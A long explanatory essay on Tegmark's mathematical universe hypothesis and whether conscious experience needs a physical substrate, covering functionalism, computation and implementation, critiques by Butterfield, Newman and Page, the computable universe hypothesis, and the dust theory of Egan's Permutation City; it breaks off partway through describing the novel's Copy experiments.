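# The mathematical universe hypothesis and whether conscious experience needs a physical substrate

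## What would it mean for experience to have no physical substrate?

The mathematical universe hypothesis is the physicist Max Tegmark's claim that the physical world is a mathematical structure, an object of the same general kind as the whole numbers. Tegmark also holds that every other mathematical structure exists in the same sense as ours. Some of those structures would be complex enough to contain minds, and if Tegmark is right, those minds have experiences even though nothing outside the structure runs them. In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), a character reaches a similar conclusion through the "dust theory", which holds that the moments of a mind could be scattered anywhere in space and time and still form one continuous life.

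A substrate is whatever carries a mind, such as neurons in humans or perhaps silicon chips in some future mind. Many people believe that the substrate could be something other than neurons. Getting from that belief to the claim that a mind could have no substrate at all takes several more steps, and each needs its own argument.

### Abstract and physical objects

Rocks, trees and people are concrete objects, and this section uses "physical" to mean the same thing as "concrete". Numbers and pure sets are abstract, if they exist. Philosophers agree about such examples but have never settled on a definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abstract Objects* (2001), the closest to a standard definition is that an abstract object has no location in space and causes nothing. The number seven, for example, isn't anywhere and has no effects. The definition fits some cases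 poorly. Chess looks abstract, yet it seems natural to say that people invented it at some time and place. Philosophers who think that abstract objects exist are called platonists, and those who deny it are called nominalists.

An experience does not seem to belong among abstract objects such as the number seven, because it happens at a particular time. Tim Maudlin's *Computation and Consciousness* (1989) gives the example of a toothache at 12:05. Tegmark's *The Mathematical Universe* (2007) avoids this problem by making time part of the mathematical structure, much as a videotape holds a whole story at once without changing.

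A mathematical structure, in Tegmark's sense, is a set of abstract elements with relations between them, and the elements have no properties beyond those relations. One of his examples has two elements, 0 and 1, and one operation: 0+0=0, 0+1=1, 1+0=1 and 1+1=0. Renaming the elements "even" and "odd" turns these equations into the rules for adding even and odd numbers. Only the names have changed, so Tegmark counts the two as a single structure.

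### What a computation is

A computation consists of a set of states and a rule for moving between them. A very small one will serve here and later. It has three states, A, B and C, and a button, and at every tick it follows this table:

| Present state | Next state, button untouched | Next state, button pressed |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | A |
| B | C | A |
| C | A | A |

If nobody presses the button, the machine cycles through states A, B and C forever. If we number these states 0, 1 and 2, the rule is f(n) = n + 1, except that f(2) = 0. A run applies f repeatedly, giving n → f(n) → f(f(n)) and so on. Tegmark describes digital computers in general this way, treating the whole memory as one long binary number and the program as a function from each such number to the next. Pressing the button applies a second function, g(n) = 0. So the machine is itself a mathematical structure with three elements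 and two functions, and state A is nothing more than the state that a press leads to.

Another machine has a disconnected button, so it cycles through A, B and C whatever anybody does. If both machines start in A and nobody presses either button for an hour, they go through the same sequence of states. The philosopher David Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, calls the states of a particular run a trace. He distinguishes the trace from the machine, which includes every transition in the table whether or not the run uses it. Facts about the unused transitions, such as what would have happened if someone had pressed the button at B, belong to the machine's counterfactual structure. Much of the later argument rests on whether an experience could depend on facts like these.

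A physical system implements a computation when it carries that computation out. *Computation in Physical Systems*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, surveys several rival accounts of implementation. Suppose a timer switches a lamp from off to dim to bright and back to off, and a reset switch turns it off from any setting. If off is matched with A, dim with B and bright with C, the lamp implements the three-state machine. According to Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, this is because the lamp's causal structure mirrors the machine's table. For example, being dim reliably causes the lamp to go bright at the next tick, or to go off if someone has pressed the reset switch. A clerk who moves a pebble among three bowls according to written instructions would implement the machine too. A computation fit to describe a brain would have states with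 a great many parts, and Chalmers also requires each part to correspond to a distinct part of the physical system.

### Functionalism, and what substrate independence leaves in place

Computational functionalism is the view that, as Colin Klein puts it in *Computation, consciousness, and "Computation and consciousness"*, "being the right kind of computer is enough to be conscious". Maudlin adds that, on a computational theory, a system has an experience when it is actually running the appropriate program, while being able to run it gives only the capacity for consciousness.

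Functionalism is popular but far from settled. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) sorts fourteen challenges to the idea that digital computers could be conscious. Some of them directly target functionalism, such as the claim that only living, self-maintaining systems have experiences. The argument from conscious computers to disembodied minds starts with functionalism, so anyone who finds such a challenge convincing has little reason to accept the argument's first step.

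Substrate independence usually accompanies functionalism. Nick Bostrom's *Are We Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003) gives the standard statement, that mental states can arise on "any of a broad class of physical substrates" if the system implements the right computational structures and processes. Maudlin explains why the class is so broad. A valve lifter can have many shapes and compositions, but it has to be strong enough to lift a valve, which rules out a weak photon. A computation has no such mechanical job, so its physical requirements are slight. To follow a machine table, though, a system still needs enough distinguishable states, a way to read and change its memory, and enough physical structure to support the transitions, including those that would have occurred on other inputs.

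Substrate independence is the claim that a mind does not need any particular material. Inferring from this that a mind needs no material at all is a logical mistake. A chair can be made without wood, without steel, or without any other given material, but it must be made of something. Minds may differ from chairs in this respect, but substrate independence gives no reason to think so.

### Four claims

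Four claims of rising strength need separating:

1. The any-hardware claim: a mind can run on any suitable hardware.
2. The scattering claim: a mind's states can lie far apart or out of order, with nothing passing from one to the next.
3. The record claim: a static record of the states is enough.
4. The structure claim: the abstract structure is enough, even if no record of it exists anywhere.

The any-hardware claim follows from computational functionalism and the assumption that different materials can implement the same computation. It covers cases such as slowing a simulated person down, or moving the simulation to a different make of computer halfway through a thought. Campero and colleagues report a puzzle about whether pausing a computation for 1,000 years in the middle of an experience would stretch the experience or leave the subject feeling nothing in between. A functionalist can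 at least reply that the subject will never notice, because the next state is the one the table requires and contains no sign of the gap. In all these cases, each state still causes the next.

The any-hardware claim does not cover scattering. Suppose that a lamp in Sydney is off on Monday, a lamp in Lima is dim on Tuesday and a lamp in Oslo is bright on Wednesday. If the owners telephone one another and set each lamp according to the last, the three lamps and their owners are running the three-state machine very slowly, and the any-hardware claim covers them. If the owners are strangers and the lamps happen to be in those states, the lamp in Sydney did nothing to make the lamp in Lima dim. Counting the strangers' lamps as a run requires holding that states form a sequence because of how their contents fit together, and that a causal link would add nothing. In *The Dust Theory*, a set of notes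 on the novel, Egan supplies the premise that there is nothing more to causality than the correlations between states, though he does not take the theory very seriously himself. On Chalmers's definition of implementation, by contrast, the strangers' lamps do not implement the machine, because no reliable causal transition connects them. One can therefore consistently accept the any-hardware claim and reject scattering. Maudlin has a related intuition that, since a pain is a single, unified occurrence, the physical activity that supports it is presumably causally connected as well.

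A stored record involves no activity. Someone could write ABCABC on a sheet of paper, or store every state of a person's brain over a lifetime on a disk, and put it away in a drawer. Tegmark argues that a record would be enough even for a whole simulated universe. The computer could store the complete four-dimensional history without computing anything, and the world "should still feel as real to its inhabitants". This requires the extra premise that experience depends neither on activity nor on counterfactual structure, meaning what the system would have done in other circumstances. That is a large premise. The sheet reading ABCABC is equally a record of the machine whose button works and of the machine whose button is dead. If the difference between those machines could ever affect experience, then the sheet does not determine what experience goes with it, or whether any does.

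Someone could accept scattering but not records. They might hold that every moment of a mind has to be a real episode in a working system, one that would have gone differently on a different input, but that the episodes can take place anywhere and at any time. A thousand lamps in a thousand towns, each with a live reset switch and each running for one tick, would meet this condition, and a sheet of paper would not. The ordering of the claims is slightly loose here, since someone could also insist that a record counts only if its pages are in the right order, but it is hard to see why the order would matter when nothing passes from page to page.

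The structure claim holds that experience doesn't need even a written record, and it depends on two premises. The first is platonism, the view that the structure exists even if nobody has written it down. A nominalist can accept the record claim but reject the structure claim, because on this view the written record exists and the unwritten structure does not. Platonism is not enough on its own, since a platonist can believe in numbers and still think that experiences, unlike numbers, have to happen somewhere. The second premise is that existing as mathematical objects do is enough for experience. Tegmark writes in *Is "the theory of everything" merely the ultimate ensemble theory?* that "Physical existence is equivalent to mathematical existence."

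In *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) goes through all four claims. He begins with simulated people whose computers may run slowly, intermittently or in scrambled order. He then argues that a simple clock simulates a whole world if one has a book that lists what each tick stands for. But anyone with the book can read it at any pace, so he concludes that the clock is unnecessary, and that the book is only a way of looking at a world that exists regardless. The argument depends mostly on the clock example, in which the book supplies all the content of the simulated world and the clock only counts. Moravec counts the clock as a simulation because he accepts every mathematically possible decoding of a process. He accepts them all because he sees no obvious cutoff point, though Chalmers's definition offers one.

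Tegmark does not need the argument from computers. His main argument for the hypothesis starts from the assumption that there is an external reality independent of human beings. If that argument works, brains and computers have always been mathematical structures. In one sense experience would then still have a physical substrate, but "physical" would no longer be the opposite of "abstract". Objections to scattering or to records therefore weaken the argument from computers without affecting Tegmark's main argument, and a flaw in his argument would not refute the dust theory.

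### Chronology

The debate began with two arguments against functionalism. Hilary Putnam argued in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary open physical system implements every finite automaton, which would make computation useless as a foundation for the mind. In 1989 Maudlin argued that a computational theory of consciousness conflicts with the principle that experience depends only on the physical activity at the time.

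Egan published the short story "Dust" in 1992 and built *Permutation City* around the same ideas two years later. Moravec's *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence* first appeared in the magazine *Telepolis* in June 1996. Egan, who credits a reader with showing him the essay, describes its ideas as "essentially identical to the Dust Theory". Moravec's starting point is also close to Putnam's, since both hold that one can find any computation in an ordinary object by choosing a suitable mapping. Putnam took this as a reason to give up functionalism, but Moravec accepted that minds could be found in rocks.

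Chalmers published his reply to Putnam in 1996. That same year, Tegmark wrote his first paper equating mathematical existence with physical existence, which he published in 1998. His argument from an external reality and the name "mathematical universe hypothesis" came later, in his 2007 paper.

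## What does the mathematical universe hypothesis say, and does its argument work?

Most people who believe in a physical world think that it existed before humans did and would carry on without them. Tegmark calls this the external reality hypothesis. In his 2007 paper he argues that anyone who accepts it should also accept the mathematical universe hypothesis (MUH). The argument has five steps:

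1. An external physical reality exists, completely independent of human beings.
2. A complete description of that reality must be free of human "baggage", meaning words and concepts that make sense only to humans.
3. Whatever has a complete, baggage-free description is a mathematical structure.
4. Two structures that match perfectly, element for element and relation for relation, are one structure.
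5. So external physical reality is a mathematical structure.

Tegmark's own summary uses only steps 2 and 3. He uses step 4 to defend saying that the world is a mathematical structure, whereas a physics textbook would say that mathematics describes the world. Solipsists reject step 1, and some followers of the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics may reject it on the grounds that there is no reality without observation. Most critics accept step 1 and object to a later step.

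Physical theories usually combine equations with words that connect the equations to what people observe. Tegmark calls these words "baggage". His extreme example is the Norse myth in which a giant tree supports the Earth. The myth is all baggage, because nothing in it defines "tree" or "Earth". Defining a tree as an arrangement of atoms would reduce the share of baggage, and defining that arrangement as a state of quantum fields would reduce it further. A complete theory would have to make sense to aliens or future supercomputers that share none of our concepts, so Tegmark concludes that it would have no baggage.

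Little of a statement's meaning remains once its human concepts are removed. Tegmark reduces "God created Adam and Eve" to a set of three elements and a relation that holds only from the first element to each of the other two. This structure leaves out both omnipotence and creation, so it would equally describe a hen that laid two eggs.

### One group in three notations

Tegmark's main example of a baggage-free description is the earlier structure with the elements 0 and 1, which mathematicians call the group with two elements. Besides numbers and the words "even" and "odd", he writes its rules in letters:

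| Numbers | Letters | Words |
|---|---|---|
| 0 + 0 = 0 | e × e = e | Even and even make even |
| 0 + 1 = 1 | e × a = a | Even and odd make odd |
| 1 + 0 = 1 | a × e = a | Odd and even make odd |
| 1 + 1 = 0 | a × a = e | Odd and odd make even |

Replacing 0 by e, 1 by a and + by × turns the first column into the second. Tegmark treats all three columns as one structure, just as "4", "IV" and "four" name one number. He can also encode the structure as the digits 11220000110. The first three digits stand for one set, one relation and two elements. The next four mean that the relation takes two inputs from the set and gives an output in it. The last four, 0110, list the outputs.

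A perfect match is called an isomorphism, which is a one-to-one correspondence between elements that preserves every relation. Here the correspondence f sends 0 to e and 1 to a, and f(x + y) = f(x) × f(y) for all x and y. For instance, f(1 + 1) = f(0) = e, and f(1) × f(1) = a × a = e. The reverse pairing, which sends 0 to a and 1 to e, fails because f(0 + 0) would be a, while f(0) × f(0) would be a × a = e. So the two elements differ, even though neither has any property apart from the way it combines.

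### The bird and the frog

Since Tegmark makes time part of an unchanging structure, he needs to explain why the world seems to change. He does so by distinguishing the outside view of a mathematician studying the whole structure (the "bird perspective") from the inside view of an observer living in it (the "frog perspective").

In a world of particles that obey Newton's laws, the bird sees all times at once, and each particle is a strand of spaghetti in four-dimensional spacetime. A particle that the frog sees moving at constant velocity is a straight strand, and a pair of orbiting particles is two strands wound into a double helix. The frog itself is a thick bundle of tangled strands, which correspond to particles that store and process information. Tegmark calls such an observer a self-aware substructure. He writes that this processing gives rise to self-awareness at each position along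 the bundle, and that the frog perceives the series of perceptions as the passage of time.

That last part needs a premise about minds that the five steps don't include. Someone could agree that a brain is a pattern in spacetime and still deny that a pattern of information processing is enough for experience. Tegmark's premise is that consciousness is the way information feels when being processed. He states it in *On Math, Matter and Mind* (Hut, Alford and Tegmark, 2005), a three-way debate between physicists, and concedes there that nobody has proved it. The MUH therefore implies the conclusion about disembodied minds only when combined with something close to functionalism.

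Deriving the frog's view from the bird's view is hard even in ordinary physics. Tegmark considers it one of the most important problems in theoretical physics, because testing a baggage-free theory requires working out what its inhabitants would see. He suggests starting with the structure's symmetries, the ways of rearranging its elements that leave every relation intact. For example, a vector space has a special point, the origin. Physical space does not appear to have one, so a vector space has too much structure to be the space we live in.

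Bernal, Sánchez and Soler Gil (2008), in *Physics from scratch*, took this suggestion further. They began with a smooth four-dimensional space with a collection of permitted coordinate systems at each point. In each system, one coordinate, t, is distinguished from the other three. Their main postulate is a symmetry between any two permitted systems: ∂t′/∂t = ∂t/∂t′, and likewise ∂x′ᵢ/∂xⱼ = ∂xⱼ/∂x′ᵢ for the remaining coordinates. Physically, this means that when two observers compare their clocks and rulers, neither set is privileged.

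Only four types of geometry satisfy the postulate. One is the spacetime of general relativity and another is a generalisation of Newton's. The third is a mathematical mirror image of Newton's with no classical counterpart, and the fourth treats all four dimensions alike, as ordinary geometry treats the three dimensions of space. Bernal and colleagues present this result as support for the MUH. But they assumed four dimensions rather than deriving them, and they recognised relativity among the results because they already knew the theory. They also reject the claim that reality is identical to structure, partly because it leaves the experience of "now" and the felt qualities of perception unexplained.

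### From one structure to all of them

The five steps concern only our own structure. Tegmark sorts parallel universes into four levels. The first three are distant regions of space, regions with different physical constants, and branches of the quantum wave function. All of these belong to the same mathematical structure as we do. Level IV is the collection of all mathematical structures, each as physically real as ours.

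Tegmark first argued for Level IV in 1998 by comparing three possibilities. If the physical world is completely mathematical, then all, some or none of the structures that exist mathematically also exist physically. Observation rules out "none". "Some" leaves the awkward question of why only those structures exist physically. For example, the proton is about 1,836 times as heavy as the electron, and it would be odd if a world with that ratio were real while an equally consistent world with a ratio of 1,996 were not. Tegmark chose "all" because it avoids this question.

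In *Parallel Universes* (2003), Tegmark based Level IV on two separate assumptions: that the physical world is a mathematical structure, and that all mathematical structures exist "out there" in the same sense, which he called mathematical democracy. By 2007 he no longer treated the second assumption as separate. He wrote that Level IV is "not optional", because under the MUH our structure is a physical world without anything being added to it. Stephen Hawking had asked what breathes fire into the equations and makes a universe for them to describe. Under the MUH nothing has to, so any other structure that contains observers is also a physically real world to them.

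The 2003 version was more careful. Even if our world is a mathematical structure, concluding that the other structures are physically real requires platonism, because they can't be physically real unless they exist. A nominalist about mathematics could hold that our world is a structure and the others are fictions. Tegmark's reply in *Shut up and calculate* (2007) is that mathematical structures simply exist, without being created or being anywhere in particular. This states platonism without arguing for it. For a platonist, though, the inference is good, because if our structure has no extra ingredient that makes it physical, the others can't be missing one.

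### Does a complete description exist, and what must it leave out?

Step 2 specifies what a complete description would have to be like, but it doesn't guarantee that there is one. The argument therefore needs an unstated premise that reality can be completely described. Piet Hut, one of the three participants in the 2005 debate, doubts this premise. He expects science to come ever closer to understanding reality, perhaps without end, but thinks it may have to give up the idea of a description along the way. He points out that quantum mechanics has already overturned the classical idea that every detail of a particle's state can be described.

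Hut also thinks that physics has so far described only objects, whereas every experience also has a subject. He imagines people in a world where nothing repeats, and so there are no clocks. They might never discover time, but it would be a mistake to conclude that clocks produce time. He thinks the inference from "no brains, no experience" to "brains produce experience" is just as hasty. Tegmark mainly objects that this outlook is defeatist, and he admits that the objection is emotional. Hut gives no positive reason to think that a complete description is impossible, but if it might be, step 2 is insufficient on its own.

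The third debater, Mark Alford, rejects the link from mathematics to matter. He argues that physics and mathematics have both changed greatly, and he sees no sign that either will stop changing. Tests of fundamental theories also grow more expensive, so a "final" theory might survive mainly because nobody could afford to refute it. Alford also doubts the claim that aliens would agree with us about mathematics. We would decide which of their activities to call mathematics, so the agreement might reflect only our choice. He imagines aliens who consider Fermat's last theorem proved because they have checked millions of cases, and others who build excellent machines using what look to us like rules of thumb. He notes that the grammar of one's native language feels "out there" in the same way that mathematical truths do.

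These objections count more against Tegmark's confidence than against his argument. Step 2 requires a baggage-free description to be possible, which could be true even if no human or alien ever found one. The objections do count against a second kind of support that Tegmark offers, from the history of science. He claims that the MUH explains why mathematics works so well in physics, and he predicts that physicists will go on finding mathematical regularities. He also says that a convincing demonstration of true randomness in the laws of physics would refute the hypothesis. The regularities favour a world with a rich mathematical structure over a chaotic one, but they can't show that the world is that structure, because we would see the same regularities if the world merely had it.

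The move from step 1 to step 2 has a more serious problem. If reality is independent of humans, then a complete description of it shouldn't rely on peculiarly human concepts. But Tegmark needs the much stronger claim that a complete description mentions only abstract elements and their relations. Electric charge, for example, may be more than the way charged things behave towards each other. It may have a nature of its own that no list of relations would capture, a view philosophers call quidditism. If quidditism is right, charge had that nature long before there were humans, and the external reality hypothesis is still true.

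Tegmark considers the possibility that the universe consists of some stuff that a mathematical structure describes perfectly but that has further properties. He treats this as a view for people who reject the external reality hypothesis, which seems to be a mistake for the reason just given. He also replies that the further properties would have no observable effects. That is a good reason to keep them out of physics, but a weaker reason to deny that they exist. The claim is also disputable for conscious experience, the case that matters most here, because someone who thinks the painfulness of a toothache is more than a pattern of relations will say that people observe it all the time.

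### Having a structure and being one

If a complete mathematical description of the world exists, then the world has the structure described, but Tegmark must still show that the world is that structure. The philosopher of physics Jeremy Butterfield argues in *Our Mathematical Universe?* (2014) that Tegmark can't. Butterfield distinguishes the "is" of "a is b", where one thing has two names, from the "is" of "Max is tall", where Max has one property among many. He accepts that the physical world instantiates a mathematical structure, as Max instantiates tallness, but denies that it is identical with one.

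Butterfield's reason comes from the difference between applied and pure mathematics. Applied mathematics describes the flow of spilled milk by assigning positions, velocities and densities to small volumes of it. An applied structure, in his sense, is an assignment of physical quantities like these. A pure structure, such as a group, has elements and rules but no physical quantities. Something with physical content can be an instance of a pure structure without being identical to it. For example, the members of a family of six can serve as the elements of a six-element group, but the family isn't the group, because it has physical properties such as a total mass.

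Butterfield therefore accuses Tegmark of equivocation. He can accept that the universe is a mathematical structure, if this means an applied structure. As a somewhat reluctant platonist, he can also accept that all mathematical structures are equally real, if this means pure structures. But it doesn't follow that our universe is one of many equally real structures of the same kind, because "structure" means something different in each premise.

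Tegmark's defence relies on step 4. He argues that if physical reality is isomorphic to a mathematical structure, then it fits the definition of being that structure. In his view, the family's mass is not a counterexample, because the six-element group is not a complete description of the family. A complete description would include mass as one more set of relations. Similarly, the lamp that cycles through off, dim and bright matches the three-state machine in one respect but has a weight, a colour and a price that the machine lacks. A description of the entire universe would include all such properties.

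This answers the examples but not the objection behind them. Isomorphism is a relation between structures, so comparing the world with a structure requires treating the world as a set of elements with relations between them and ignoring anything else it may be. If there is nothing else, Tegmark is right that the two are identical, but otherwise the comparison leaves something out, and even a perfect match will not reveal the omission. Step 4 therefore adds very little to step 3, and step 3 is true only if everything about the world is relational, which is most of what the argument was supposed to prove.

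### Newman's objection

The mathematician Max Newman raised a related difficulty in 1928, in reply to Bertrand Russell. Russell had argued that we know only the structure of the external world and not the character of the things in it. Newman replied that such knowledge would be almost worthless, because a collection can have any structure as long as it has enough members.

We can give a spoon and the Moon the structure of the two-element group by defining an operation on which spoon with spoon gives spoon, spoon with Moon gives Moon, Moon with spoon gives Moon, and Moon with Moon gives spoon. Any two things can be given this structure in the same way, so we learn only that there are two of them when we are told that some relation gives them this structure. Russell could avoid this problem by requiring a real physical relation, such as causation, but then he would be claiming to know more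 than structure.

Tegmark's relations are tables of the kind Newman had in mind. Tegmark discusses the "Newman problem" only in passing, as the worry that any structure can form part of a larger one. He replies that the larger structure would be a different theory, but this doesn't solve the problem of the spoon and the Moon.

Tegmark has a better answer. Newman's objection assumes a collection of things that exist first and could have any number of relations imposed on them. On the MUH there are no such things. The two-element group is just a pattern, not a spoon and a Moon with an operation added, and the claim that reality is a particular pattern isn't trivially true of every large enough collection. But this answer leaves Tegmark with no way to distinguish physical structures from merely mathematical ones. Russell could at least try to, by saying that the relations in physical structures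 are real causes. Tegmark can therefore answer Newman this way only if he accepts Level IV, on which there is no such distinction.

### Which descriptions give the same structure?

If the world is a mathematical structure, there ought to be a fact about when two descriptions pick out the same one. Tegmark has changed his mind about how to decide this. In 2007 he counted two definitions as equivalent if each could generate the other's relations by composition, which means feeding the output of one function into another. One of his examples is Boolean algebra, the logic of true and false. He defines it first with eight relations, including "not", "and" and "or", and then with only "nand" (written |), which is false only when both inputs are true. Nand can generate all the others. For instance, "not x" is x|x, and "x and y" is (x|y)|(x|y). Tegmark therefore treated the two definitions as describing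 the same structure, although he scored the long one at 72 bits of complexity and the short one at 16.

Tegmark (2026) uses a narrower rule in *Defining the mathematical family tree with a minimal programming language*, a catalogue of 88 structures last updated on November 23, 2026. He calls a choice of sets and functions a presentation. A mathematical structure is a class of presentations that differ only in their labels, so two presentations describe the same structure exactly when they are isomorphic. Presentations that generate each other by composition share a "closed mathematical structure". "Nand" alone and the pair "not" and "and" are two structures under the new rule, because relabelling can't turn one table into two. He chose the narrower rule because the broader one sometimes merges objects that mathematicians treat as distinct, including two different groups with 260 elements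 each.

The section of the paper on physics connects the choice of rule to what an observer inside a structure could do. Tegmark describes four observers, each more capable than the last:

- The first can't see the labels on elements, and so can't tell isomorphic presentations apart.
- The second can also use the result of one measurement as the input to another, which makes presentations with the same closed structure indistinguishable.
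- The third can also check whether two results agree and act on the answer.
- The fourth can also search through every element there is.

Suppose the world consists of the whole numbers, positive and negative, with addition as the only function. No procedure for adding arbitrary numbers is guaranteed to produce zero. The fourth observer can still find zero by searching for the number that leaves every other number unchanged when added to it. Tegmark thinks that humans come close to the third observer, and that the fourth doesn't exist in our universe because nobody has access to more than a small fraction of it.

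None of this is an argument for the MUH. Tegmark now writes of a physical system as being described by a structure, "or optionally even being one", and calls the second idea controversial. The new rule also creates a small puzzle for anyone who accepts that idea. Isomorphism doesn't depend on anybody's abilities, which suits a reality independent of observers. But together with Level IV it implies many distinct worlds whose inhabitants could never tell them apart by composing measurements. Whether these count as one world or several would matter to any scheme that assigns weights to structures, and convenience in cataloguing groups doesn't seem like the right way to settle it.

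### Can contradictory structures exist together?

In 2006 the physicist Don Page objected to Level IV in *Predictions and Tests of Multiverse Theories*. He argued that different mathematical structures can contradict each other, and that contradictory ones can't coexist. For example, one structure might imply that spacetime exists and another that it doesn't. Page called the coexistence of all structures "logical nonsense" and concluded that a single structure must describe ultimate reality.

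Tegmark replies that structures don't assert anything, so one can contain a spacetime and another lack one without contradiction. This seems right. The angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees on a flat surface and to more than that on a sphere, and geometers study both surfaces. They would contradict themselves only if they made both claims about the same surface.

Page's and Tegmark's positions are closer than they sound. Page allows that one could index each statement by the universe it describes and combine the indexed statements into something bigger. Tegmark points out that any two structures can form a third, which contains the elements of both, with no relations linking one structure to the other. An observer in either part would notice no difference. A finite number of Level IV universes could therefore be parts of a single structure, as Page would like. Combining infinitely many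 is harder, and a structure of all structures would have to contain itself, which could lead to a paradox like the one Russell found in the set of all sets that are not members of themselves.

### Gödel and the computable universe hypothesis

Tegmark was more worried about Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems. In 1998 he had adopted David Hilbert's criterion that mathematical existence requires only freedom from contradiction. Gödel had shown that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, and that it leaves some statements about whole numbers neither provable nor refutable. Similarly, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing had shown that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually halt. Tegmark feared that a universe whose structure included such undecidable relations would be inconsistent or somehow undefined.

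He illustrated the problem with twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Let T(n) be true if there is a twin prime larger than n. A program can look for one by trying each number after n. If there is none, the program will run forever. In 2007 nobody knew whether there are infinitely many twin primes.

Nobody knows now either, although mathematicians have made progress on a weaker question by bounding the smallest gap between consecutive primes that occurs infinitely often. The twin prime conjecture is that this gap is 2. Yitang Zhang proved in 2013 that it is less than 70 million, and a collaboration that included Terence Tao lowered the bound to 246 the following year. The bound stayed there until August 2026, when Stadlmann (2026) lowered it to 240 in *Bounded gaps between primes*. In September Weijie Su of OpenAI announced a bound of 186, with a proof in which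 an AI model supplied key steps. Su told Han Yangmei (2026), in *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读*, that a proof of the conjecture remains a long way off, because the method faces an obstacle that finer calculation can't remove. In late November Tegmark still listed the conjecture as unsolved.

The 2007 example doesn't quite show what Tegmark wanted. If there are infinitely many twin primes, a program that always answers "true" computes T(n) correctly. If there are only finitely many, a program that compares n with the largest one computes it correctly. By ordinary logic, one of these programs works, and both halt. We don't know which one works, but human ignorance should be irrelevant to a reality independent of humans. The 2026 paper gives a better version, in which T(n) is the smallest twin prime greater than n. If there are only finitely many twin primes, that function has no value for large n.

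Tegmark's solution is the computable universe hypothesis (CUH), which restricts the MUH. It states that computable functions define the structure of our external reality, meaning that for each relation there is a program that always halts with the right answer. This requirement applies to the relations in the structure, not to the passage of time within it, so the CUH does not mean that a computer computes our history step by step. A stricter limit would allow only finite structures, whose relations fit into finite tables. Looser limits would allow relations that take infinitely many steps to evaluate, or structures with uncountably many elements, such as the real numbers.

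If Level IV contains only computable structures, it has only as many members as there are whole numbers, because a finite string of symbols can specify each one. Defining the full collection takes infinitely many relations, so the collection is not itself a computable structure. It is therefore not a member of itself, which removes the threat of a Russell-style paradox.

The restriction to computable structures is also hard to reconcile with mathematical democracy. In 1998 Tegmark objected that the rival view gave some structures physical existence and denied it to others for no good reason. He acknowledges the problem and guesses that the uncomputable structures were an illusion, too poorly defined to exist in any meaningful sense. But uncomputability doesn't obviously make a structure poorly defined. The 2026 paper includes a function H(m, n) that equals 1 if program m halts on input n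 and 0 if it runs forever. No program computes H for all inputs, yet Tegmark remarks that any given program either will or will not halt, in which case H always has a definite value. To rule out H, he would need something like the finitist doctrine he mentions, that a mathematical object exists only if one can construct it from whole numbers in finitely many steps. The external reality hypothesis does not support that doctrine.

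### The cost of giving up the continuum

The biggest problem with the CUH is that it conflicts with nearly all successful physics. Newton's theory, general relativity and quantum field theory all use real or complex numbers for quantities such as positions, field strengths and quantum amplitudes. A typical real number has infinitely many digits with no pattern, so a program can't finish reading it as input. A program also can't always tell whether two numbers are equal, even when it can calculate each of them to any precision. If their difference is zero to a million digits, a later digit might still not be zero, so the program can never safely stop and conclude that they are equal.

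Tegmark considers two ways out. One is to replace the real numbers with algebraic numbers, which are solutions of polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients, like the square root of 2. Programs can add, multiply and compare these exactly. But integrating an algebraic function can produce one that isn't algebraic, and classical physics relies on integration to solve its equations. This approach would also rule out the exponential function, and it is unclear how to formulate part of modern particle physics without it. The other is to suppose that nature is fundamentally discrete and only looks continuous. Air, for example, consists of separate molecules, but the equations for sound treat it as a smooth substance and work very well.

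In the 2026 paper, Tegmark has the same sympathies but is more cautious. He writes that no experiment has given solid evidence that anything infinite exists physically. The most precise measurements in physics, of length changes in gravitational wave detectors, reach about one part in 10²², and a 128-bit number on a computer is precise enough to record them. But he declines to say whether a structure that contains H, or a function on the real numbers, is well defined. He also grants that physicists still lack a fully workable theory without the continuum. So the MUH has no answer to the worry about uncomputable relations if it keeps the continuum, and giving up the continuum would, for now, mean giving up the physics that made a mathematical universe plausible.

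Simulated minds have a more secure place in Level IV than we do. A digital computer that simulates a brain is a finite structure, like the three-state machine but far larger, so it would belong to Level IV under even the strictest limit Tegmark considers, short of there being no structures at all. Tegmark holds that nobody needs to run such a simulation, and he doubts that even a memory stick containing its description has to exist.

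## What is the dust theory in Permutation City?

Egan's *Permutation City* (1994) reaches the idea of minds without hardware by starting from a simulated mind, whereas Tegmark starts from physics. In the novel, a scanner can read every psychologically relevant detail of a living brain. A computer can then run the result as a Copy, which lives in a simulated room or city at least seventeen times more slowly than a person. In 2045 Paul Durham, a well-off Sydney man with a philosophical obsession, makes a Copy of himself to experiment on. His first four Copies shut themselves down within fifteen minutes of waking, so he secretly disables that option for the fifth.

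The novel assumes that Copies are conscious. Durham considers the debate about whether they are a distraction, since a Copy can't doubt its own experience and nobody else can prove or disprove that it has any. He wants to know what a Copy's experience depends on inside the computer.

### The three experiments

In each trial, Durham runs two identical Copies and gives both the same sights and sounds, but alters the computation of only one. Each Copy counts aloud to ten, one number per second, and never learns whether it is the altered one or the control.

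| Experiment | What Durham changes | First trial | Last trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Time between complete descriptions of the Copy (normally 1 millisecond) | 5 milliseconds | 10 seconds |
| Two | Order in which the computer produces the states | Reverse | Pseudo-random |
| Three | Location of the computation | 500 clusters of processors around the world | 1,000 clusters, with parts and moments of the Copy assigned at random |

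In the last trial of experiment one, the computer never completely describes the Copy between the start and end of its count. During this trial the Copy prods a cut on its arm, and the cut stings. Its final state will include a memory of the sting, but "Pain was more than the memory of pain", and the Copy wonders what the sting itself consists of. The sting might consist of the many partial results that the computer generates while calculating the next complete state, since these at least imply what happens in between.

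Experiment two returns to the normal interval, so ten seconds of the Copy's life consist of 10,000 states. In the reverse trial, the computer starts with the brain as it will be after the count, including its memories of counting. In later trials, the computer produces the odd-numbered states before the even ones, then every hundredth state in a hundred passes, and finally all 10,000 in a shuffled order. The Copy asks Durham to count on a screen during a shuffled run. Durham has to play a recording instead of counting live, because the computer can't produce a later state without data on what the Copy will have seen by then. Shuffling therefore works only for a mind whose inputs are fixed in advance.

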